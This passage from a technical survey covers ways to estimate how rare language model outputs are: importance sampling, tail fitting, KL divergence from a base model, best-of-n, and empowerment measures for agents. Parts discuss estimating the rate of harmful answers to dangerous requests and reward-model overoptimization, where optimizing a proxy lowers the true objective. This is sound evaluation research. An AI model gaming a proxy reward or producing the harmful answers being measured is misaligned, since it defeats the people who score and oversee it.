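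Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs likely to produce the target token. They were more accurate overall than the other two, which extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better extrapolation method split each recorded activity pattern into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real patterns into about 4 billion artificial ones. The other fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and was barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

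Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation was worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that hit the target. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular output of a good cryptographic hash function, but it is easy to estimate how often random inputs would give it, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

Wu and Hilton's comparison made the methods look more usable than they were. Many estimates were zero, so they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not normally have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which would give an infinite number of bits. Recombination avoided zeros but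 overestimated the probabilities, especially the smallest, and so would give too few bits.

Parulekar and Liu's method works in stages on the model's internal activity. Its estimates were less biased than recombination's, but their errors varied more from token to token. It samples from a fitted distribution of activity instead of real inputs, and some of its worst underestimates of the probability came from a poor fit in the tail. It ranked first or nearly first when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while recombination did better when underestimates were penalised heavily. Underestimating the probability exaggerates the optimization score, so an evaluator who would rather understate the score might prefer recombination.

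Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. Their target was a harmful answer to a given request. They sampled from a substitute, which was the same model with its internal activity pushed in the direction that makes harmful answers more common. Pushing harder produces more hits but moves the substitute further from the original model, so they searched for a setting that balanced these effects. On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

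The method also produced much smaller estimates. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, or 37.5 bits. A rewording of the same request gave 1.5 in a thousand, or 9.4 bits. Direct sampling confirmed that the most dangerous rewordings produced harmful answers, but no feasible number of samples could confirm the 37.5-bit estimate.

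*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. It samples whole answers from a version of the model's distribution tilted towards the rare behaviour. It reaches these answers through a series of random changes, so it doesn't need a modified model.

A substitute suited to one target can give a poor estimate for another. Liu and colleagues set up two such methods, one of them Angell and colleagues', for a rare kind of toxic story, then reused the samples for a milder and more common kind. Both methods' estimates were only about 40 per cent of the true probability, which would add about 1.3 bits to the score. Liu and colleagues' own method was usually within 2 per cent, because it kept sampling from the original model. This matters to an evaluator scoring several results of different quality from one set of samples.

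### Fitting the tail

When the target lies beyond all the samples, the remaining option is to fit a curve to the best of them and extend it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this because a model in use receives far more queries than anyone can test. They began with the probability p that a query produces some unwanted behaviour when someone samples answers to it repeatedly. They converted p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumed that for high scores

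ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Statistical theory predicts this kind of straight line for the tails of many distributions. The researchers estimated a and b from the ten highest scores and extended the line.

Most tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of a particular sentence or key word as a stand-in for useful instructions, which takes only one run of the model. One task was to forecast the share of queries on which the key word's probability exceeded a set level, when that share was too small to show up in the test set. This is the same problem as estimating the probability behind a score in bits. With 100 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 7 on average, or 2.8 bits, and with 1,000 queries they were off by 2.5 bits. A simpler method that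 fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 11 to 13 bits.

Another task was to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28 per cent of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

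### Signs of a bad estimate

An estimate is weak if it depends on a few samples. In importance sampling, the evaluator can check the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the hits' weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. If one hit out of a hundred carries 90 per cent of the total weight, the effective sample size is about 1.2, and leaving that hit out would raise the score by 3.3 bits. For a fitted tail, the evaluator can repeat the fit with different samples. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many test sets, the error fell by about half, which means that much of the error had come from which ten queries happened to score highest.

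A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In Liu and colleagues' story test, random grouping had by far the largest effective sample size, but nine runs in ten returned zero. A substitute distribution can also miss the most common kind of hit without any sign of this in the weights. When Liu and colleagues tested requests about illegal goods on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one method with a learned substitute returned zero in all five runs of 1,024 samples. Direct counting had found about one hit in 400, so plain sampling would have found two or three per run on average. The rule that turns no hits in 10,000 samples into "at least 11.7 bits" applies only to independent samples from the baseline.

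Changing where the stages fall shouldn't change the score by more than the random error. Six stages of one in four and four stages of one in eight should both give 12 bits. If one gives 12 and the other 15, the samples in one of the runs may all have descended from a few early programs and missed other ways of reaching the target. Several complete runs from new starting samples can reveal this, but a longer run from the same survivors may not.

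To test an extrapolation, the evaluator can fit the curve to the weaker results and check whether it predicts how rare the best observed results are. The Nemotron curve would fail this test once the data included answers of a few thousand tokens. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since the Avida curve was smooth up to 48 operations and jumped at the next point. It is safer to report the score at the last point with reliable data as a minimum, because a better result cannot score lower on the same baseline.

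## Measuring a trained model's distance from its base model

When a target is too rare for any of these estimates, an evaluator can instead measure how far training has moved the model from its base model. This doesn't require specifying a goal or finding a sample that hits the target. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the trained and base models, which Garrabrant's measure also uses. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes it as measuring "how much optimization we have done", which is exactly right in one special case but not in most training.

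### Computing the divergence

Write π for the trained model and π₀ for the base model. Then

D(π‖π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log π(y) − log π₀(y)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the logarithms add. The evaluator samples an answer from the trained model, runs the base model on the same text, subtracts the base model's log-probability from the trained model's at each token, and sums the differences. Here is an invented answer of four tokens.

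| Token | Probability, trained model | Probability, base model | Difference, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1 |

The sum is 2 bits, because the trained model gives this answer a probability of 0.108 and the base model gives it 0.027, a quarter as much. The evaluator repeats this for many answers to many prompts and averages the results. If three more answers came to 5, −1 and 4 bits, the estimate would be 2.5 bits.

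As the −1 shows, a single answer can be more likely under the base model, so an estimate from a few samples can be negative even though the true divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes a steadier method. At every position, both models assign a probability to each possible next token, so the evaluator can average over all of them instead of using only the sampled token. Suppose the first token in the table has a single alternative, with a probability of 0.2 under the trained model and 0.8 under the base model. Sampling contributes 2 bits or −2 bits, depending on which token is drawn, but the full average is always 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

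Amini and her co-authors tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, after training it to write favourable film reviews. The divergence was 6.76 nats, or 9.8 bits. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats for the simple method and 0.11 for the steadier one, so the steadier method needs about half as many samples for the same precision. A third method, common in training software, adds a correction so that no sample contributes a negative amount. It averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its estimates varied so much because the trained model occasionally wrote an unfavourable review of a kind the base model often wrote, and these few samples received very large corrections.

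All of these methods require the probability that each model assigns to each token of a supplied text. Anyone with both sets of weights can calculate these probabilities, but a user who sees only a product's answers can't. The two models must also receive the same prompt. Many systems drop unlikely tokens before sampling, and if the base model's settings drop a token that the trained model uses, the divergence is infinite. For an agent that runs programs or reads web pages, the evaluator leaves out the text they return, because its probability given the agent's actions is the same for both models and cancels.

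### From divergence to target size

Suppose a system draws answers from the base model until one falls in the best fraction q of the base model's answers, then returns that one. Every answer it can return is 1/q times as likely as under the base model, so the divergence is exactly log₂(1/q) bits. If q is 1/4,096, the divergence is 12 bits, which is also the optimization power of an answer at the threshold. The average optimization power is higher, at 13.4 bits, because most of the returned answers are better than the threshold. The extra 1.44 bits, or 1 nat, is also the average optimization power of the base model's own answers.

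Most training doesn't simply filter the base model's answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, include a short proof that covers any policy whose answers always land in the target:

D(π‖π₀) = log₂(1/q) + D(π‖the base model filtered to the target)

Suppose the coding agent always returns a program from the fastest 1/4,096 of the base model's programs, and its divergence from the base model is 60 bits. The target accounts for 12 bits. The other 48 come from choosing among the fast programs in different proportions from the base model. Garrabrant's measure, with its arguments swapped, counts only the 12. An evaluator who knows only the 60-bit total can't calculate the size of the target.

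A policy's divergence from its base model sets an upper limit on its average optimization power. If a policy averages m nats, its divergence is at least m − 1 − ln m nats. This minimum comes from Cross and colleagues' exponential formula, which gives the policy that reaches a given average with the least divergence when each answer's value is its optimization power. An average of 12 bits therefore requires a divergence of at least 7.5 bits.

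The limit applies to every ranking of the answers, including one chosen afterwards. A fair coin has zero divergence from itself, so it can't average more than 1 nat on any goal, although any single string of thirty flips scores 30 bits on the goal of producing that string. An evaluator can therefore rule out a high average score without knowing the model's goal, but only when the divergence is small, which it rarely is for long answers.

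### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model and keeps the highest-scoring one. An evaluator can calculate its divergence from the base model without either model's probabilities.

Let v be the share of the base model's answers that a given answer beats, and suppose for now that no two answers tie. For a single draw, v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a v below some level t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ. Its density is the slope of that curve, nvⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n makes an answer nvⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the base model does. The logarithm of this ratio is

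ln n + (n − 1) ln v

The remaining step is the average of ln v for the kept answer. The chance that −ln v exceeds s is the chance that v is below e⁻ˢ, which is e⁻ⁿˢ, and a quantity with this distribution averages 1/n. The divergence is therefore

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For optimization power, let u = 1 − v be the share of base-model answers at least as good. The score of a single draw, −ln u, exceeds s with probability e⁻ˢ, which is how the lifetime of a light bulb behaves if it never ages and lasts one year on average. The best of n draws has the highest score, so it corresponds to the last of n such bulbs to fail. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average. The next takes another 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes one more year. The average optimization power is the sum:

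1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n nats

| n | Divergence, in bits | Average optimization power, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| 60,000 | 14.4 | 16.7 |

Once n is large, both columns grow by about 1 bit each time n doubles, and they stay about 2.3 bits apart. Both measures are valid, but the divergence is zero when no selection takes place, whereas optimization power includes the bits that even a random draw scores. If one system is reported at 10.8 bits and another at 8.5 bits, both may be best-of-1,000, measured in different ways.

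At a divergence of 8.5 bits from the base model, best-of-n averages 10.8 bits of optimization power, while filtering to a fixed share averages 10.0. No policy with that divergence could average more than 13.2 bits.

### When answers repeat or tie

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, though researchers had treated it as exact for years. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the better answer's probability rises from one half towards 1. Since that probability can at most double, the divergence levels off at log 2, which is 0.69 nats or 1 bit, whereas the formula gives 8.5 bits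 at n = 1,000.

The derivation above fails in this example because it treats v as continuous. Once the best available answer has been drawn, further draws change neither the policy nor its results. The average optimization power levels off at 1 bit too, so the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n is also only an upper bound.

Different answers with equal scores have the same effect. If a quarter of the base model's programs pass a test and the system picks at random among those that pass, best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 2 bits, however many different programs there are.

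Beirami and colleagues also showed that if different answers never tie and none has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 1,000 and answers no likelier than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Most long pieces of text are far less likely than that, but short factual answers are not. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma 9B questions such as what the capital of France is, the formula was already quite inaccurate at n = 20. For such cases they propose an estimate that also uses the base model's probability of the chosen answer. It followed the true divergence closely in their examples, though it can vary a lot from one run to the next.

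### Divergence that reaches no target

Suppose the coding agent's training also taught it to put a comment above every line. If the base model would have done so half the time, independently for each line, the comments in a 100-line program add 100 bits of divergence. They don't make the program run faster, so the agent's optimization power for speed is unchanged.

Suppose there are four equally likely programs: a fast one and a slow one with comments, and the same two without. A calculation over outcomes instead of texts would ignore the comments and distinguish the programs only by speed.

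| What the trained model does | Divergence over texts | Divergence over running times |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds comments, fast or slow as before | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always writes a fast program, comments as before | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always writes the fast program with comments | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The divergence over texts is at least as large as the divergence over outcomes if the same text always leads to the same outcome or mixture of outcomes. Grouping texts by their outcome can hide a difference between two models but can't create one. People use text probabilities because they are available directly from the models, whereas the evaluator couldn't estimate outcome probabilities.

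The divergence is a sum over tokens, so it grows with the length of the answer. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats, or 144 bits, over an answer of 10,000 tokens. An evaluator should state whether a figure is per token or per answer, and how long the answers were.

Under best-of-n, the density ratio depends only on an answer's rank, so the divergence over texts equals the divergence over ranks, with no such excess. Comments become more common only if the scoring rule gives higher scores to answers that contain them. This makes best-of-n a useful standard of comparison for other kinds of training.

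### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this comparison with models from the GPT-3 series. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, another network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so optimizing them hard enough can produce answers that people like less.

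Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the divergence from the initial model grew. The initial model had already been trained on human demonstrations, so the distances don't start from a raw base model.

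The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence in nats, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the divergence where it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold for very small divergences, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.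 The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

Divergence is a good yardstick within one method but a poor one for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in the gold score, and still more before that score began to fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that nobody should use divergence to compare amounts of optimization across algorithms. They pointed out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising either score, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead.

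OpenAI described the same finding as "not all nats are equal". In its summarization work and similar projects, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. By the formula, best-of-64 has a divergence of at most 3.2 nats, yet the best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the best-of-64 version could visit many more websites.

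In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Whether limiting divergence makes a model safer is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the base model could already do.

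### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Reinforcement learning moves a model much less far from its base model than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers written by someone else. Reinforcement learning still looks inefficient compared with best-of-n.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Alibaba's model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated worked solutions from a larger model, and the other received a reward only for correct final answers.

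| Average score, per cent | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning was better at mathematics, yet it diverged much less from the base model on both reasoning and other tasks. Ranking the two copies by divergence would therefore have picked the wrong one as the stronger optimizer of mathematics scores. The researchers also looked at which words had moved most in the models' rankings of likely next tokens. Reinforcement learning had mainly promoted words that link steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation had moved many words unrelated to the task, much like the comments in the coding example. *SRFT* (2025) reports the same contrast for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose token probabilities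 barely changed under reinforcement learning but changed far more under imitation.

Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that this happens because reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it produces itself, so each step shifts probability between answers that were already fairly likely. Imitation moves the model towards somebody else's answers, which may be very unlike its own. To test this explanation, they compared four training methods on science questions. The two that used the model's own answers produced much smaller divergences at the same accuracy, whether or not they also used wrong answers.

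Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, for a pass-or-fail reward and under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy with the smallest divergence from the starting model. If the model could represent every possible policy, that policy would be the filtered base model, with a divergence of exactly log₂(1/q) and no excess. In practice, training can end far from this result, as Gao and colleagues found. Their reward was graded rather than pass-or-fail, and neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

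### What the excess predicts

The part of the divergence that reaches no target is still informative. When a model learns a new task, it often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, even though calculating the divergence uses no data from the old tasks.

Researchers trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks to see how much they had forgotten. Among copies that did equally well on the task they were trained for, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained by imitation.

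Researchers studied the cause of forgetting in a small network trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different policies could be perfect. The network had also learned to recognize pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. Across about 500 runs of each training method, a single curve relating forgetting to divergence from the base model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

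The researchers also tested the effect of divergence separately from that of the training method. They calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence and trained a network on them. This network forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning.

Their best predictor was the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one used so far. It is the average, over the base model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the base model is to give an answer than the trained model is. In the digit experiment, the usual direction was almost as good, at 93 per cent. But the reversed version can't measure target size. A system that returns only the best 1/4,096 of the base model's answers gives all the others a probability of zero, so its reversed divergence is infinite, while its divergence in the usual direction is 12 bits. Papers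 use the phrase "KL from the base model" for both directions, so an evaluator has to check which one a figure refers to.

The relationship also looks weaker in other work. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the reversed divergence and forgetting across several models, training methods and datasets, so a linear fit explains 27 per cent of the variation. Some models with a larger divergence had forgotten less than models with a smaller one. The divergence estimates came from 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody knows why the relationship holds, or whether it holds for the largest models.

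### Where the divergence sits in a reasoning model

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) found that reinforcement learning changes a reasoning model at only a few points in its answers. It compared two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with their base model, token by token, on problems from a mathematics competition. The version trained with DAPO had almost no divergence at more than 83 per cent of positions, even though DAPO does not penalize divergence. The version trained with SimpleRL, which is more restrictive, had almost none at over 98 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions.

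These percentages come from Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with an even mixture of the two. It can't exceed 1 bit at any position, even when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows. However, adding up the values at each position doesn't give the divergence of a whole answer. A small share of positions also doesn't guarantee a small total. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, 2 per cent is 200 positions, and if each contributed half a bit of KL divergence, together they would contribute 100 bits.

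The few token positions that training changes have a large effect on accuracy. When the base model wrote the answers but a small fraction of the tokens came from the trained model, accuracy rose to the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested which measure best finds the tokens that matter to a trained model's accuracy. One rule replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities was large. Another replaced the base model's token if training had made that token much less likely. The second rule matched the trained model's accuracy after replacing about 10 per cent of tokens, and the first needed clearly more. A large divergence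 shows that the two models disagree, but not whether training made the chosen token more or less likely.

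## Measuring control over the future without naming a goal

An evaluator can calculate how far a model diverges from its base model without knowing the model's goal, but this measures how differently the two models write, not what either can bring about. Empowerment also requires no goal, and measures how much an agent's actions can change its own later situation. Both quantities are expressed in bits.

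### How many futures an agent can choose between

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the idea in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a standard that could guide any animal or robot, without having to design a separate utility function for each. They noticed that very different creatures do well by keeping their options open. A chimpanzee with high status has a wider choice of mates, and players of the board game Othello improved when they learned to seek positions with more possible moves.

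Counting an agent's actions isn't enough to measure its control, because many actions may have the same effect. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, which the three published in the same year, gives the example of an agent that has a hundred actions but no control, because it perceives the same result whichever one it takes.

Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the agent as sending a message to its own future. The message is the sequence of actions A that it takes over the next n steps, and the received signal S is what its sensors register after the last one. Empowerment is the most information the message can carry:

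empowerment = the largest value of I(A; S) over all probability distributions for A

Here I(A; S), the mutual information, is how many bits of uncertainty about S disappear, on average, when somebody learns A.

A simple example is an agent on an endless square grid that can sense its position. At each step, it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 61 cells for five steps. The moves determine the final cell, so the information they carry about it is greatest when the agent makes all 61 cells equally likely. It then equals log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Walls reduce the number of cells the agent can reach.

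| Starting point | Cells within five moves | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 61 | 5.93 |
| Beside a long wall | 36 | 5.17 |
| In a corner | 21 | 4.39 |

When results are uncertain, counting outcomes no longer works. Suppose an agent has two switches for two lamps, and each switch lights the wrong lamp 10 per cent of the time. There are still two outcomes, but the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1, because you can't be certain from the lit lamp which switch the agent pressed.

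Empowerment and optimization power have the same value in one simple case. If the baseline makes all 61 cells equally likely, an agent that reaches the single cell it likes best scores 5.93 bits of optimization power. But it gets that score only if it reaches the cell, whereas its empowerment is 5.93 bits before it moves, whichever cell it likes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) relates empowerment to KL divergence in a way that also covers actions with uncertain results. Each action leads to its own distribution over future states. Empowerment equals the KL divergence of the most distant of these distributions from their average, where the average is weighted by the mixture of actions that maximizes the information between action and future state.

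### What counts as a different future

Empowerment doesn't rank outcomes, but someone still has to decide what counts as a distinct outcome. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The two differ only if the outcome includes the reader's sense of their own hands as well as the visible page. Klyubin and colleagues count whatever the agent itself can perceive. If a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular brain cell fire, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment unless the patient perceives the result.

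The grid shows how much this choice can matter. If the agent can push a box and sense where the box is, its empowerment near the box rises as high as 7.79 bits, because it can reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If it can't sense the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that won't move blocks some paths and lowers empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest.

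Definitions also differ in which moments they cover, and *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces the changes. In Klyubin and colleagues' version, the agent fixes all its moves in advance and only the final observation counts. In Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 version, the agent can react as it goes and every observation counts. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, let the evaluator pick any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations. On the open grid, each of the 3,125 sequences of five moves leaves a different record of positions, so counting the whole record gives 11.6 bits, almost twice the figure for the final position.

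Empowerment also depends on the number of steps. In a closed room of 10 by 10 cells, an agent with five steps has 4.39 bits of empowerment in the corner and more in the centre. With 18 steps it has log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, in both places, because it can reach every cell from any other. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that the number of steps is arbitrary and doesn't reflect how much the agent cares about the distant future. It also gives cases in which two states have equal empowerment for every number of steps, although one gives the agent more control over its path.

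### The information that actual behaviour carries

All these figures describe an agent's position rather than its skill. A program that moves at random has 4.39 bits of empowerment in the corner, the same as any other agent with those moves. Armstrong's idiot king likewise has power because he is king. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this maximum potential empowerment in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. They distinguish it from effective empowerment (a term from *Learning to Assist*), which is the information that an agent's actual policy carries.

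On the open grid, if an agent chooses each of its five moves at random, its moves carry 5.07 bits of information about its final position. This is less than the maximum of 5.93 bits because random moves often cancel out and leave the agent near the start. If the agent always walks straight up, its moves carry 0 bits, since anyone who knows its policy can already predict where it will be.

For longer behaviour, *Learning to Assist* calculates how much information each of the agent's actions carries about the state a random number of steps later, with shorter delays more likely. It then adds up these amounts over the states the agent visits, giving less weight to later states.

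An action can't carry more information than there was uncertainty about which action the agent would take. If an agent has two possible actions and is 99 per cent likely to take one of them, its action carries at most 0.08 bits. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this limit to find text that would give a person little control if they wrote it themselves, so that an assistant can write it for them.

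Effective empowerment is an odd measure of skill. A thermostat that always turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above has 0 bits of effective empowerment, because the temperature determines its action. Yet it may have considerable optimization power for keeping the room at 20 degrees. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that an agent pursuing a known goal without any randomness generates no information through its actions.

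An agent that pursues each goal in a fixed way generates information only if its goal varies, and then no more than the goal itself contains. If an evaluator sets one of four equally likely tasks, such an agent can generate at most 2 bits over the whole run. It would score 0 if it got the same task every time. A comparison of two agents is therefore fair only if they had the same mix of tasks.

Abel and colleagues describe a related trade-off between an agent's empowerment and its plasticity, which they define as the information that the agent's observations carry about its later actions. They show that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity, over the same stretch of time, can't add up to more than a fixed limit. With two possible actions and two possible observations, the limit is about 1 bit per step.

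They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light comes on at random, so the mouse can learn a lot from the light but can't control it. At the other end, the lever determines whether the light is on, so the mouse has full control of the light but learns nothing from it. An agent can alternate between learning and controlling, so an evaluator who measures only one phase may get a misleading score.

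### Estimating it from an agent's text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents a method for measuring effective empowerment when both observations and actions are text. Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work with text, because the same state can be described in many ways. For example, "The agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states.

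The method starts from records of many runs. Each sample consists of an observation, the action that followed, and an observation from a random later point in the same run. A language model made for comparing texts turns each of the three into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Two predictors then learn to recognize the real later observation among others taken from different runs. One sees the current observation and the action, while the other sees only the current observation. With enough training, each predictor's score approaches the logarithm of how many times likelier the later observation is, given what the predictor has seen, than it is in general. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves

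log P(later observation | current observation, action) − log P(later observation | current observation)

Suppose a page appears later in 40 per cent of the runs in which the agent clicked a link, but in only 10 per cent of all runs from the same starting page. When the page appears after that click, that sample contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average over all samples estimates effective empowerment. The subtraction works only if the two predictors' remaining errors cancel on average, which Song and colleagues say isn't guaranteed.

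The agents' prompts include goals to vary their behaviour, but the estimate uses neither goals nor rewards. Song and colleagues expect it to correlate with average performance over many goals. *Learning to Assist* proves that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward over a long enough period. The proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it favours better actions according to a particular formula. Real tasks don't spread rewards evenly over all the pages of a website, so the proof gives a reason to look for a correlation but doesn't guarantee one.

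### Results in small games

Song and colleagues first tested their estimates of empowerment on two games in which they could also calculate it directly from the recorded moves. In one, the agent moved around a 5 by 5 grid with boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rank correlations between the estimates and the direct calculations ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes, with only two squares to move between, scored very low. It scored higher with an open route, and higher still when it could move the boxes.

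The method was also more accurate than direct counting when observations on the grid were reworded, with a typical error of 0.05 bits compared with 0.30. Its results for the Tower of Hanoi are harder to interpret. The main comparison gives an error of 0.13 bits, but an appendix reports an average estimate of only 0.03 bits for reworded observations, when the true average was about 0.30.

Differences in effective empowerment between agents mostly matched differences in their performance. When Song and colleagues stopped asking the model to reason in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its previous three responses raised its Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored higher than smaller ones, but Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's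 Llama 3.2 showed no such pattern.

### Results on websites and with software tools

WebArena is a benchmark made up of working copies of websites. Song and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and Qwen2.5-32B in four of its domains: the programming site GitLab, the discussion site Reddit, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. Each cell below gives an OpenAI model's success rate and effective empowerment.

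| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11%, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.51 bits | 12%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 5%, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.71 bits | 17%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 9%, 0.36 bits | 15%, 0.46 bits | 17%, 0.36 bits |
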